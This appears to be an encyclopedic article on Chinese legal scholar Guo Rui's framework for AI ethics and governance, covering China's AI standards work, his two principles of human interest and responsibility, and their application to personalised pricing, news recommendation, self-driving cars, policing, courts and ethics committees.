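# Guo Rui's framework for AI ethics and governance in China

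## Guo Rui and China's work on AI standards

Guo Rui (郭锐) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on corporate law, disability rights and the ethics of artificial intelligence. In 2020, as an associate professor at the law school of Renmin University of China in Beijing, he published *人工智能的伦理和治理* (*The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). His framework rests on two principles: that AI should ultimately serve human welfare (the principle of fundamental human interest), and that it must be clear who is responsible for an AI system's development and use (the principle of responsibility).

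Both principles had already appeared in January 2018, in an official white paper on technical standards for AI. A standard is a published technical or management specification, often voluntary, that an inspector can check a product or organisation against. Most standards cover subjects like file formats, terminology and test methods. China's standards bodies decided early that their work on AI should also cover ethics, and Guo's framework developed as part of that work.

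### Career

Guo took two law degrees at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, then a master's degree and a doctorate at Harvard Law School. In *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, a fall 2025 interview in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, he recalled that his teachers at Harvard included William Alford, a specialist in Chinese law; the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy; and the corporate law scholar Reinier Kraakman.

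Much of Guo's research concerns how the Chinese state turned its enterprises into corporations. He argues that the central government was pursuing its own political project, bargaining with local governments and Party organs over who would control the assets, and that strong Party committees inside firms are an intended part of the system. The conventional view saw the change as a step towards a liberal market economy, and so treated the committees as a flaw in China's imitation of one. Guo says China's corporate code reads much like Delaware's but follows a different logic.

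A Harvard Law School project on disability drew Guo into disability law, a field he had not planned to work in. He later led a disability law clinic at Renmin. *Rui Guo*, a profile by Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, describes the clinic as nationally influential. At Renmin he also taught corporate law and AI ethics and directed the Center for Social Responsibility and Governance.

According to the author note in his book, Guo sat on two subcommittees of the national committee for information technology standards, one on AI and one on user interfaces, and headed research on social ethics for the national AI standardization group. An undated profile by Future Forum, *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, calls him the lead expert of that group's ethics research.

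Guo has since left Renmin. *Rui Guo*, a speaker profile from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, still listed his Renmin post when he spoke at the association's 2023 conference. The Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies lists him as a 2024–25 visiting scholar at both the center and Harvard Law School, and refers to his Renmin professorship in the past tense. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review introduced him the same way in fall 2025.

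### How China makes AI standards

The Standardization Administration of China, which oversees China's standards system, is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under China's cabinet, the State Council. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, does the most to bring information technology standards together. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) call it the main player in the field in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, an analysis for the US think tank New America.

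In 2018 the Standardization Administration added the national AI standardization group (国家人工智能标准化总体组), for which Guo led the ethics research. This group and the AI subcommittee on which he sat are the two specialist bodies that steer China's work on AI standards. They later jointly guided the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, which the institute compiled.

Chinese standards work also feeds into ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee run by the world's two main standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. They created the subcommittee in October 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, when 19 countries had full membership. The institute coordinated a large Chinese delegation, which presented the new white paper there. Companies such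 as Tencent and Huawei sent people, as did several universities, including Renmin.

The meeting set up one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups, on computational approaches, trustworthiness and use cases. An official from the institute became convener of the study group on computational approaches. The parent committee signalled that it would ask for a wider remit, so that SC 42 could study social questions such as algorithmic bias. If the remit had stayed purely technical, a Chinese text on AI ethics would have had little bearing on the committee's work.

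China had several reasons to work on AI standards. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for world leadership in a number of AI fields by 2030, uses the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times, almost as often as the word for "policy", according to Ding and colleagues. Companies whose patents are included in a standard collect royalties from everyone who builds to it. Common formats let firms pool data and connect their systems, and agreed tests for products such as service robots may prevent accidents that would turn the public against them. Officials also speak of a "right to speak" (话语权) in international bodies, a phrase that reflects a long-standing complaint that China was absent when others wrote the rules of the global internet.

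### Why a voluntary standard can act like regulation

Chinese standards can change what companies do even when they are not legally binding. Chinese laws are often general, and standards spell out what they require in practice. Auditors can then check companies against those requirements, which is why Ding and colleagues describe domestic standards as closer to a form of regulation.

A later technical document, China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists 31 categories of risk in an appendix, from the promotion of ethnic hatred to gender discrimination. Companies must mitigate all of them in what their systems generate, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government rules and company policies. The comparison also describes a government licensing system for generative AI services. A firm that needs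 a licence to operate has a strong reason to treat technical requirements as if they were law.

Ethical principles are harder to write into standards than technical requirements are. A tester can measure a face recognition system's error rate and compare it with a threshold, but no comparable test exists for whether a system benefits human welfare. Someone first has to turn the principle into narrower requirements, such as that a company keep certain records or submit to certain reviews. In 2018 that work had barely begun. An appendix to the white paper lists about 200 AI-related standards that China had published, was drafting or had proposed. Twenty of them were on their way to international adoption, 19 on biometrics and one on robots.

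### The 2018 white paper

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (2018) compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* and put it on its website on January 24, 2018. A department of the Standardization Administration guided the work, so some accounts name the Administration as the publisher. More than 30 organisations took part. Of the 30 that Ding and colleagues list, 21 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, SenseTime and the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Five are universities, including Renmin, where Guo taught.

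The white paper is a plan for a system of standards, not a standard itself. The institute described it as a first link between AI technology, industry and standardization, open to constant revision. The plan has five layers, from foundations to applications, with safety and ethics as a category that cuts across all five. It also lists 23 standards that China urgently needed. According to the preface, China and the rest of the world stood at roughly the same starting line, so China could win the "commanding heights" of standards by acting quickly. In *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, researchers at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, interpreted the white paper as a sign that the government wanted to use technical standards to help govern AI at home and abroad.

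Guo's part was the section on safety, ethics and privacy, about three pages in a document of more than fifty. The evidence for his authorship is the Chinese author note to his book, where the publisher credits him with writing the section. The English version of the note says only that he took part in drafting the white paper, and his Harvard profile is no more specific. No source contradicts the Chinese note, and the section's subject matches the research he later led for the standards group.

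The ethics passage, which contains the two principles, is part of a longer argument about safety that Ding (2018) translated into English in *Translation*. Guo argued that designers may not foresee an AI system's risks because, once started, it makes decisions without further instructions. Nuclear technology needs heavy infrastructure that governments can control, whereas AI needs only computers and the internet, and programs spread in ways that are hard to track. Without the usual means of control, regulators have to make sure that AI meets ethical requirements, beginning with design goals that agree with the interests and morals of most people. In his view, the law should also set out the rights and duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and end users.

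The last steps of this argument are weaker than the first. Developers whom the authorities cannot trace are also the least likely to follow ethical requirements, so ethics in design does little about the danger that Guo used to motivate it. It is more effective with large, visible companies, where the premise about infrastructure matters less. That premise is also less true now that training the most capable models takes very large data centres.

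He was more concrete about privacy. Data rules at the time relied on consent, and AI undermines consent because it can infer things nobody agreed to disclose. A person's online behaviour may reveal facts about friends, relatives and colleagues who were never asked. Guo therefore wanted the law to regulate the collection and use of data whether or not the user had agreed, and to begin regulating inferences that go beyond what people consented to reveal. He also proposed research on "algorithmic agents", programs that would grant or refuse access to personal data on an individual's behalf, depending on the situation.

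### The 2019 risk report

The Standardization Administration then commissioned a report devoted entirely to AI ethics, according to the IAPP profile. Guo led the drafting, and the national AI standardization group published the report. The publisher's author note to Guo's book gives the report's title as 人工智能伦理风险研究, roughly "Research on the Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence", and its date as May 2019. Some profiles repeat these details, but other references differ on the title and month.

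Guo had supplied one section of the white paper, to which dozens of organisations, most of them companies, contributed. The new commission, from the state's standards authority, put him in charge of a whole study of ethical risk. Like the white paper, the resulting report was research, and companies could not be audited against it. The book followed in August 2020, fifteen months later by the publisher's dating, and its table of contents ends with a chapter on managing ethical risk.

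### Who has a voice in the standards

Ding and colleagues noted that the white paper's contributors included no major civil society group of the kind leading the discussion of AI ethics in the United States, such as the AI Now Institute, the Partnership on AI and a workshop community on fairness in machine learning. They argued that if Chinese officials and experts managed to shape international standards, policy could shift towards government-driven technical organisations and away from independent voices.

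The list supports the part of this argument about China, although the contrast with the United States is less sharp than it looks, because large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. The international part was a forecast, and the early signs were mixed. A senior director at Huawei became chair of SC 42, but the American National Standards Institute won a contested election to run its secretariat, which has an important guiding role. Since then, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Beijing's AI diplomacy has shifted from exporting infrastructure and the technical standards that come with it towards remaking the global rules and institutions of AI governance, while Washington is withdrawing from such work.

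Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that he sees himself as a translator, a bridge-builder and a critic. As a translator, he explains Chinese law to Americans and American law to Chinese readers. As an example of bridge-building, he described a class he taught for many years with Alford, in which Harvard students negotiated for the Chinese government and Renmin students for the American one in disputes such as World Trade Organization cases. As a critic, he studies how law enables and constrains power in every system, and he wants people to ask "who benefits from legal reforms, whose voices are missing".

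That is very close to the question Ding and colleagues had raised about the white paper, but Guo was speaking seven years later, after he had left Renmin, and about his scholarship in general. His section of the white paper is better evidence of how he worked inside the system. There he warned that government departments and their staff might misuse citizens' personal data, a pointed warning in a document compiled by a state institute. Ding and colleagues found the white paper's treatment of privacy thoughtful and at times frank. Guo also argued for safety and privacy in terms an industry ministry could accept, saying that people have to trust AI before the technology can develop.

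## The two principles: fundamental human interest and responsibility

Guo's two principles start from a view of how AI differs from earlier technology. According to the publisher's summary of Guo's book, earlier technologies were tools, whereas AI takes part in human decisions, which is the source of its ethical problems. AI may take part because it can act on its own or because people give it a role in their decisions when they put it to use.

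People can give even very simple systems a role in decisions. A formula that adds up exam marks has virtually no autonomy, but if an admissions office rejects everyone below a certain total without further review, the formula in effect determines who is rejected. The premise is useful because it does not depend on how intelligent a system is, but this also makes the contrast with older tools less sharp than the summary suggests. Banks and insurers used scoring tables in decisions long before machine learning. The argument for a difference in kind is stronger for systems that act without further instructions, the feature Guo had stressed in the 2018 white paper.

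Guo extended the argument in April 2019, in comments for a Chinese article on the risks of AI. He said that machines cannot yet make ethical decisions, but that their decisions have ethical consequences. Legal principles normally apply to those who can follow them, meaning people and organisations the law treats as persons, such as companies. But AI simulates and extends human intelligence, so in Guo's view ethical principles should apply to AI systems as well.

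It is not obvious what this means, because a system that cannot make ethical decisions cannot choose to follow a principle, and so cannot have duties in the way a company does. The conclusion makes more sense if the principles are requirements that a system must meet and that people are responsible for, much as a car's brakes must work and the manufacturer is liable if they fail. Guo's practical advice in the article fits this reading. He repeated his 2018 call for clear rights and duties for everyone from developers to users, this time so that self-driving cars and drones could come into use safely, but he proposed no duties for machines. On this reading, though, the comparison with human intelligence adds little to the argument, because the ethical consequences are enough to justify the requirements, and rules for brakes don't depend on such a comparison either.

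### The change of wording

In the 2018 white paper, Guo called his first principle the principle of human interests (人类利益原则). By April 2019 he was speaking of humanity's "fundamental interests" (根本利益), which he again paired with responsibility and described as the ultimate goal of AI. The framework in the 2020 book also uses the longer name. Neither the article nor the publisher's summary of the book explains why "fundamental" was added.

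The only real addition was "fundamental", but the English versions can make the change look bigger. Ding's translation of the white paper uses "interests" in the principle's name and "welfare" in its definition, while the Chinese text uses the same word, 利益, in both places.

The word "fundamental" could still make a difference. A university has an interest in processing applications cheaply, and applicants have an interest in fair treatment. If only fundamental interests set the goal of AI, cheap processing presumably counts for less. But someone then has to rank the interests, which the 2018 wording did not require as explicitly. The phrase is also familiar from Chinese politics, since the Communist Party claims in its constitution to represent the fundamental interests of the great majority of the Chinese people. Guo did not mention this in the article, and he was writing about humanity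 rather than one nation.

### What the principle of human interests covers

Guo introduced both principles with the claim that AI extends human values as well as human intelligence, so its developers must take those values into account. In Ding's translation, the principle of human interests includes respecting human rights, benefiting people and the natural environment as much as possible, and reducing technological risks and harm to society.

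These aims can conflict. A right normally protects a person even when ignoring it would do more good overall. A hospital might save lives by training a diagnostic model on every patient's records without asking, but each patient would lose some control over private information. The hospital should probably go ahead if the aim is maximum benefit, but probably not if the aim is respect for rights. Guo listed both aims without ranking them. He also did not rank people against the environment, although a system can serve people well while using a great deal of energy.

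Most of the work under this principle falls to governments. Policy and law should create good social conditions for AI development, teach individuals about AI ethics and safety, and make society alert to abuse. Guo added that people should watch for ethically biased decisions by AI systems, for example in university admissions.

This passage hardly mentions developers. Their responsibility is set out in the safety passage, where Guo requires design goals to agree with the interests and morals of most people. He reasoned that a system's initial settings influence what it goes on to achieve, so a system with suitable goals should make relatively safe decisions even as circumstances vary. This is optimistic, because developers usually have to give a system a measurable target in place of what they care about, and a target that works well in familiar cases can produce bad decisions in new ones.

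### What the principle of responsibility covers

The principle of responsibility applies to both the development and use of AI. In development, it should be possible to hold the responsible developers or their department to account. In use, there should be a reasonable system of liability and compensation. Ding translates the name as the "principle of liability", but the Chinese word, 责任, also covers responsibility in a wider sense, and Guo's description includes both senses.

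Guo required transparency in development. People should understand how a system works well enough to predict what it will do. They should also know how and why it reached a particular decision, which he considered crucial for deciding who is responsible. He also wanted transparency about where data comes from, and attention to the dangers that arise when several AI systems work together.

A developer can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. An engineer may know how a team built a neural network and what data it used, but still be unable to explain why the network produced a particular output. Guo mentioned neural networks as a case where people need such explanations, but he did not say what should happen when nobody can supply one. The law could forbid the system's use, or hold the developer liable whether or not anyone can explain the decision. Under the second rule, responsibility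 would depend much less on transparency than Guo assumed.

Guo's framework requires that rights and responsibilities be consistent (权责一致) when AI is used. Guo wanted future laws and policies to ensure that companies keep proper records of necessary business data, that someone supervises their algorithms, and that their commercial applications go through a reasonable review. In return, companies could use intellectual property rights or trade secrets, within reason, to protect their "core parameters". He did not specify who would supervise the algorithms or review the applications.

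He acknowledged that neither business nor government fully practised this. He wrote that engineers and design teams tended to overlook ethics, and that the industry was not used to considering the needs of everyone its products affect. Companies had also failed to balance trade secrets against transparency.

Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University whom the April 2019 article quotes alongside Guo, pointed out that an AI system may have developers, manufacturers, operators and telecommunications providers behind it. After a traffic or medical accident, it may be impossible to find one that is clearly responsible. Tian proposed designating a representative through whom the law could settle rights and responsibilities. Guo preferred to define each party's duties in advance. Guo's approach is fairer to parties who did nothing wrong, but Tian's might be easier for an injured person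 to use, because there would be a known party to pursue.

Guo had noticed in 2018 that the problem also arises internationally, because the parties behind a single AI technology may be in different countries with different rules, and no agreement binds them all. He wanted China to promote a universal set of regulatory principles and standards. Until one exists, the duties Chinese law places on developers abroad may be of little help.

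### Privacy and the government's use of data

Guo's privacy proposals apply the principle of responsibility to personal data, since a company could no longer meet its responsibility just by obtaining consent. According to Ding's translation, he also called for a definition of privacy clear enough to use in practice, and for standard procedures that designers and developers could adapt to different situations. Unlike a general duty to respect privacy, such procedures would give inspectors something to check.

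Guo's warning about the state misusing data fits less neatly. He also saw a benefit in government data, because it can help departments understand the people they serve and offer them more personal services. He asked for "sufficient attention" to the danger.

Guo was more specific about companies. The duties to keep records and accept review, as worded, concern business data and commercial applications, so they do not clearly extend to a police force or a welfare office. His proposals for regulating data are general enough to include government departments, but he did not say who would enforce them against the state. The white paper warns about harm from government systems but offers no particular remedy to citizens who suffer it.

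### The admissions example

Guo gives the example of a university that uses machine learning to assess applications. The records the model learns from may contain a bias from earlier admissions, such as sex discrimination, whether intended or not. The model may then make the bias worse as it repeats its calculations, and unless someone corrects it, the bias will persist in society.

He did not explain how a model could make a bias worse, but a hypothetical example shows one way. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for 500 places, and a committee admits 300 of the men and 200 of the women. A model trained on these decisions, with only applicants' sex as input, will estimate a man's chance of admission at 30 percent and a woman's at 20 percent. If the university then fills its places from the top of the model's ranking, all 500 will go to men, and these decisions will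 enter the records used to train the next model. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real models also use grades and other information. Removing sex from the data may not solve the problem, because other details, such as attendance at a girls' school, can reveal an applicant's sex.

Under the principle of human interests, the university and its developers have to look for the bias, and the government should make sure that staff and applicants know about the risk. The passage on safety suggests that the developers also have a duty to ask whether they gave the model the right goal. Here they had it predict what the old committee would have done, when the university presumably wanted to find the best students.

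People can accept the principle that AI should serve human interests and still disagree about what result is fair. If male and female applicants were equally qualified, a university could aim to admit them at equal rates. But if the women had lower grades because they had gone to worse schools, treating applicants with the same grades equally would produce a different admissions list from admitting men and women at equal rates.

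Transparency requires the developers to find out who made the earlier decisions and on what grounds. Checking the data for mistakes is not enough, because the records may accurately describe unfair decisions. This is probably what Guo meant when he wrote that prejudice can hide in a data set that has no problems. The developers should also be able to explain why the model gave a particular woman a low score. Guo did not say whether she is entitled to the explanation herself or whether it is enough for the university or a regulator to have it.

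If the university bought the model from a company, consistency of rights and responsibilities requires the company to keep records and accept supervision and review. The university's duties are less clear, since it is not a business. Guo's list of parties with rights and duties includes end users, and the university may be one. But he did not say how to divide the blame between a company that built a biased model and a university whose records made it biased.

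Compensation would be difficult too. In the invented example, a fair committee would have admitted 250 women, so 50 of the 800 rejected women lost a place because of their sex, but nobody can tell which 50. A court could compensate none of them or give all 800 a small sum for the lost chance, and a call for "reasonable" compensation is too vague to determine which it should do.

### Who defines a fundamental interest?

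In the white paper, Guo wrote that ethical requirements for AI should rest on deep reflection and broad consensus in society, and he presented his two principles as points on which there was already consensus. He gave no evidence of that consensus and no procedure for finding out what the public thinks. The format may partly explain these omissions, since the China Electronics Standardization Institute said in the preface that the white paper would contain only a moderate amount of opinion and use simple language.

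People also agree most easily on the most general statements. Almost everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, but disagreements begin when, for example, a university has to choose between two lists of students. Agreement on the principle is therefore weak evidence that people agree on how to apply it.

Guo wanted public opinion to shape the ethical requirements, and he also wanted policy and law to promote public education about AI ethics. Such education can make a consensus better informed, but it can also bring the consensus closer to what officials already believe, especially where independent groups have little part in the discussion. Guo did not address this difficulty. Until there is a way to consult the public, the people who draft the standards will decide in practice what counts as a human interest, and most of the white paper's contributors were companies.

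### Do the interests of most people protect minorities?

The phrase "most humans" in the safety passage is a poor guide to the treatment of minorities. A speech recognition system whose goals agree with the interests of most people may still fail for people with speech impairments. Disability is an obvious test for Guo, who led a disability law clinic, but he did not mention it in this section of the white paper.

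The best reply available to Guo is that he included respect for human rights in the principle of human interests. If rights limit what anyone may do for the benefit of the majority, the speech recognition company has to do something about the users it fails. The admissions example also shows that he cared about unfair treatment of particular groups, although women are not a minority. He may also have meant the phrase only as a minimum, to rule out systems that benefit their owners but harm everyone else.

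Guo did not say that rights come first. This is a problem because a developer who reads only the safety passage, which contains the advice on design goals, would find a majority test with no exception. Chinese policy soon became more explicit. In June 2019, a national expert committee issued eight governance principles that refer to discrimination and vulnerable groups.

### Transparency and trade secrets

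Guo recognised this conflict. He proposed letting companies protect their core parameters while others supervise their algorithms and review their products. He asked that both the review and the protection be "reasonable", but gave no rule for cases where a reviewer needs the information that a company wants to keep secret.

His division between development and use does not help here. He places transparency under development and the protection of trade secrets under use, but a model's parameters are produced during development and remain in the product. If "core parameters" means the numbers a neural network has learned, any full explanation of its decisions would include them.

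Confidential inspection reduces the conflict, because supervision of the kind Guo proposed does not require a company to publish anything. Many tests can also be done without the parameters. For example, a reviewer of the admissions model could submit the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and compare the scores. Publishing the parameters would not help most applicants, because they could not interpret them.

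Applicants cannot check the result of a confidential review themselves, so they must rely on the inspector and need some reason to believe that the inspector is competent and independent of both the company and the university. Guo wanted people to trust AI, but a secret review by an unnamed supervisor may not give them much reason to trust it.

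## How the book applies the framework, from shopping apps to courts

Guo's book has an introduction, nine chapters and a conclusion. According to the table of contents, Guo starts with the foundations of AI ethics, including a "crisis of ethical knowledge", and then discusses the defects of "moral algorithms". The term usually refers to programs with built-in ethical rules that let a machine make moral choices by itself. Chapter 1 covers the origins of AI's ethical problems and the basic principles. The next seven chapters cover, in turn, targeted marketing, content recommendation, finance, self-driving cars, sex robots, public decisions and the courts. In the last chapter, Guo proposes managing AI's ethical risks, which he presents as a new approach.

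The chapter headings show which topics Guo chose but rarely what he concluded. In finance, he looked at fraud detection and overconfidence in automated risk control. He also considered the grounds for regulating sex robots and whether people's relationship with them is one of master and slave.

### Charging loyal customers more

The marketing chapter covers a practice that Chinese consumers call 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". A shopping or travel platform records what its customers search for, what they buy and how much they pay. An algorithm can use these records to estimate how much each customer would pay, and the platform can then show two people different prices for the same hotel room. Regular customers are easy targets because the platform knows a lot about them and they may not look elsewhere.

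In 2021 a court in Zhejiang province sided with a "diamond member" of the travel platform Ctrip who had paid twice the hotel's actual price for a room. *The Dark Side of Algorithm*, by researchers at the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes this case and a similar practice in Britain, where insurers charged loyal customers more at renewal even when those customers had not become riskier to insure.

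Personalised prices can also help some buyers, as Jiao Haitao (2025) argues in *The Antitrust Position on Algorithmic Personalised Pricing*. Suppose a room costs a platform 200 yuan, and one customer would pay up to 500 yuan and another up to 300. If the platform must set a single price, it earns most by charging 500, and the second customer gets no room. With personalised prices, both get a room and the first customer still pays 500. But if the first customer would pay only 350, the best single price for the platform is 300. Personalised prices would then charge that customer 50 yuan more, while the other would still pay 300.

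The principle of fundamental human interest does not settle which of these effects matters more, because equal treatment and affordable access are both plausible human interests. Jiao would have competition authorities judge each case by its overall effects, and would leave much of the protection of individual buyers to consumer law.

Guo put the subject in a chapter on privacy. In *From Consumer Rights to Personal Information Protection*, Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) give a practical reason for doing so, which is that control over personal data can stop the practice before anyone overpays. They count the practice as "unreasonable" differential treatment, which is addressed by Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Yet they found that consumers very rarely win in court. Some platforms have also adopted subtler methods, such as keeping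 regular customers out of promotions.

One likely reason for the failures in court is that shoppers see only their own price. Wang Xiaoye (2026) reports in *The Changing Logic of Regulating Algorithmic Personalised Pricing* that even a man who runs more than ten guesthouse brands on Ctrip compares prices on two phones when he books his own trips. The principle of responsibility is more useful here. If the business records that Guo wanted companies to keep included each price offered and the data behind it, a regulator could compare prices across customers in a way no single customer can.

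Wang sees regulation moving from remedies after the fact to prevention, with transparency at its centre. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reported that several Chinese agencies announced rules in January 2026 against using consumer data to charge different prices for the same goods. The Hong Kong researchers warn that strict price equality can backfire by encouraging tacit collusion, in which competing firms keep prices high without any agreement. This could happen because a firm has less reason to cut its price to win over one customer if it must cut it for everyone.

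### News recommendations

Guo's main example in the chapter on recommendation is Toutiao, a Chinese news app owned by ByteDance. A typical news recommender uses a reader's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to open each available article. It puts the most likely ones at the top, then uses the reader's response in its next estimates. Someone who opens two crime stories will see more crime stories, and the system will collect little data on whether they would have read about pensions.

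In *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems* (2021), Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu warn that such systems can enclose people in "information cocoons", so that they miss important news and take less part in public debate. They also fear that targeted false news could manipulate opinion and markets. Guo too considered effects beyond the individual reader, giving the last part of his chapter to algorithms and the diversity of society.

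The first principle is difficult to apply because what people click on is only a rough guide to what is good for them. A platform that stops ranking by clicks needs another standard, and somebody has to choose it. Editors could give more space to important news, but readers may disagree about what is important. If the government chooses the standard, it may narrow what people read in a different way.

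Transparency may also help less here than it does with prices. *The Algorithm Paradox and Institutional Responses* (Xu Ke and Cheng Hua, 2022) reports a large survey of Chinese users. Respondents were very concerned about the risks of algorithms, but they often did not act on that concern and weighed it against the convenience of recommendations. Xu and Cheng therefore want policy to shift from making algorithms transparent to teaching people to understand them. This supports Guo's 2018 call for public education, although readers who fully understand a recommender may still find it hard to stop using it.

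### Self-driving cars

The chapter on self-driving cars covers who is responsible for a machine's decisions, as well as the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The equivalent question for cars is whom the software should put at risk when a crash is unavoidable.

Real accidents usually raise more ordinary questions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Zhang, Zhang and Tan attribute the death to Uber's decision to give passengers a smoother ride by setting the software to ignore obstacles it classified as leaves or plastic bags. The US National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers.

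Under the principle, a pedestrian's life is a more fundamental interest than a passenger's comfort. Engineers still need testing to decide how sure the software must be before it ignores an object, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag may cause rear-end collisions.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a machine share the driving. Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in *Demand Analysis and Countermeasures for AI Ethics Supervision in China*, blame a series of accidents on both exaggerated claims for driver assistance and drivers who gave up control. A rule that the driver must always watch the road would put the blame on the driver, which seems unfair if the manufacturer advertised a car that hardly needs one.

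Guo wanted legal duties for everyone from developers to users, and these could help here. The law could require the manufacturer to describe the system honestly and the driver to respond to warnings. Investigators would also need to know who or what was in control in the last seconds, which is one of the clearest uses for the records Guo asked companies to keep.

China moved faster on testing than on these questions. Arcesati (2021) reports in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests*, a study for MERICS, that regional rules for road tests date from 2017 and that the national planning agency lowered its market-share targets for autonomous vehicles in 2020 as safety concerns grew. Even where test standards establish whether a car is fit for the road, a court still has to divide the cost of an accident.

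### Predictive policing and face recognition

Guo discusses both technologies in a chapter on public decisions, titled "The Siren Song in the Ear of Power" in English. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily and so recorded more offences there. The software will rate that district as more dangerous, and the police will send more patrols, which will record still more offences.

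Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Small error rates matter when the police scan crowds. If cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alarms. Even if it finds all ten wanted people, fewer than one alert in ten will be correct.

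Better software would reduce such errors, but it would make other harms worse. Arcesati describes Chinese video surveillance projects that require software to detect Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. More accurate detection makes their persecution more effective. Arcesati adds that the Communist Party defines ethical questions in terms of collective interests, which it claims to represent. On that view, using AI against a group the Party considers a threat is compatible with protecting the majority from AI.

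Ethnic profiling is the hardest test of Guo's first principle. The principle may permit profiling if "fundamental human interest" means the interest of most people as the state defines it, but rules it out if the term includes the respect for human rights that Guo wrote into the 2018 white paper. The Chinese government's AI principles also mention human rights, but Arcesati cautions that this does not mean they endorse liberal values, so the wording alone will not protect a minority.

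Guo's second principle has the same gap, because its duties of record-keeping and review apply to companies. Chinese citizens have had some success against private users of face recognition. In 2019 a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing face scans at its entrance, and won. Lawmakers later tightened the rules on collecting biometric data. But Arcesati concludes that China's data protection rules still put almost no limits on the government's use of personal data for policing.

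### Courts

Courts can use AI to sort cases, to draft or recommend decisions, or to decide routine disputes without a judge, and these uses give the AI very different amounts of power. Zhang, Zhang and Tan give the example of software that estimates how dangerous a suspect is. That estimate may determine whether the suspect stays in jail before trial, and a suspect who cannot learn the reasons for a high score has little chance of challenging it. Guo's demand for transparency applies most directly to courts, because they normally have to give reasons for their decisions.

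Guo's book includes a section on whether algorithms will replace the justice system. He explained his views more clearly in a 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, where he described Chinese "smart courts" that began to settle disputes online in 2017 and 2018. The e-commerce company Alibaba also ran a pilot programme that, by his account, handled more than 90 percent of small claims. Guo thinks legal processes will almost certainly rely more on AI. He asked whether law would remain mainly in public courts, with rules that people can know, or move increasingly to private platforms and opaque algorithms.

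A fast system helps someone arguing over a cheap pair of shoes, who would probably never go to court. The concern is that Alibaba also runs the marketplace and earns money from its sellers. A buyer who loses needs at least a reason for the decision and a way to take the case to an independent judge.

### Indicators and ethics committees

Guo proposes managing risk continuously to address the difficulties of applying principles. The last chapter covers indicators of ethical risk, good practice, and ethics committees, using companies as the example. An indicator is something an inspector can observe or measure, such as the share of innocent people in each ethnic group that a face recognition system flags. In the April 2019 article that also featured Guo, unnamed experts called for a fairly uniform set of specific, usable indicators before AI became widespread in daily life.

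Indicators would bring the principles closer to a technical standard that an auditor can check. They also encourage companies to improve whatever the auditor measures, but someone still has to ask whether a system should exist. For example, equal error rates across ethnic groups would be a good sign in an airport passport gate but would not make a system for tracking Uighurs acceptable.

An ethics committee could ask that question. Arcesati describes Guo as a prominent scholar and government adviser who wants to turn ethical guidelines into a workable system of governance and has urged companies to set up such committees. Medicine had a practical need for them because most developers of medical AI in China were technology firms outside the existing system of medical ethics committees, and the medical committees in several provinces and cities lacked technical expertise in AI.

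Zhang, Zhang and Tan cite pages 190 to 195 of Guo's book to support the same proposal. They want AI companies and research institutes to form ethics committees that lead in assessing and monitoring ethical risks and responding to them in real time. The committees would be involved from design through research to use, rather than only approving a system once before launch. The idea thus reached a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although one of the three authors, Zhang Jiyu, was Guo's colleague at Renmin's law school.

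Megvii, a Chinese face recognition company, shows how little an ethics committee may achieve. In July 2019 it published AI principles and set up a committee of executives and outside experts to investigate problems, receive reports from whistleblowers and make recommendations to the board. Arcesati reports that one of the committee's listed international members said he had never joined, and that it was unclear whether the committee had changed anything. Megvii had argued in 2019 that it could not prevent others from misusing its products, but around the end of 2020 the surveillance research firm IPVM published new evidence that Megvii itself had developed technology to detect Uighur faces.

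A committee's power depends on details that a general call for committees doesn't specify. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists five: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Megvii's committee could only make recommendations, and its membership was in doubt. A committee that can stop a sale to the police would be stronger, but a company whose main customer is the state has little reason to create one. Chinese regulators have since proposed requiring organisations that develop AI to have ethics committees, as the draft text in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* shows.

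### AI agents that shop and trade

By 2025 Guo was writing about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people with little supervision. His article "A New Theory of Rights and Boundaries Between the Collective and Individual" uses two examples, which he described in the interview.

One example is a lawsuit over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Guo called the case "Comet v. Amazon", but Amazon is suing Perplexity, the company that makes Comet. Amazon objects that the agent enters customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI, while Perplexity argues that the agent acts for the customer and with the customer's permission. The other example is Alpha Arena, an experiment in which AI models traded cryptocurrency on their own.

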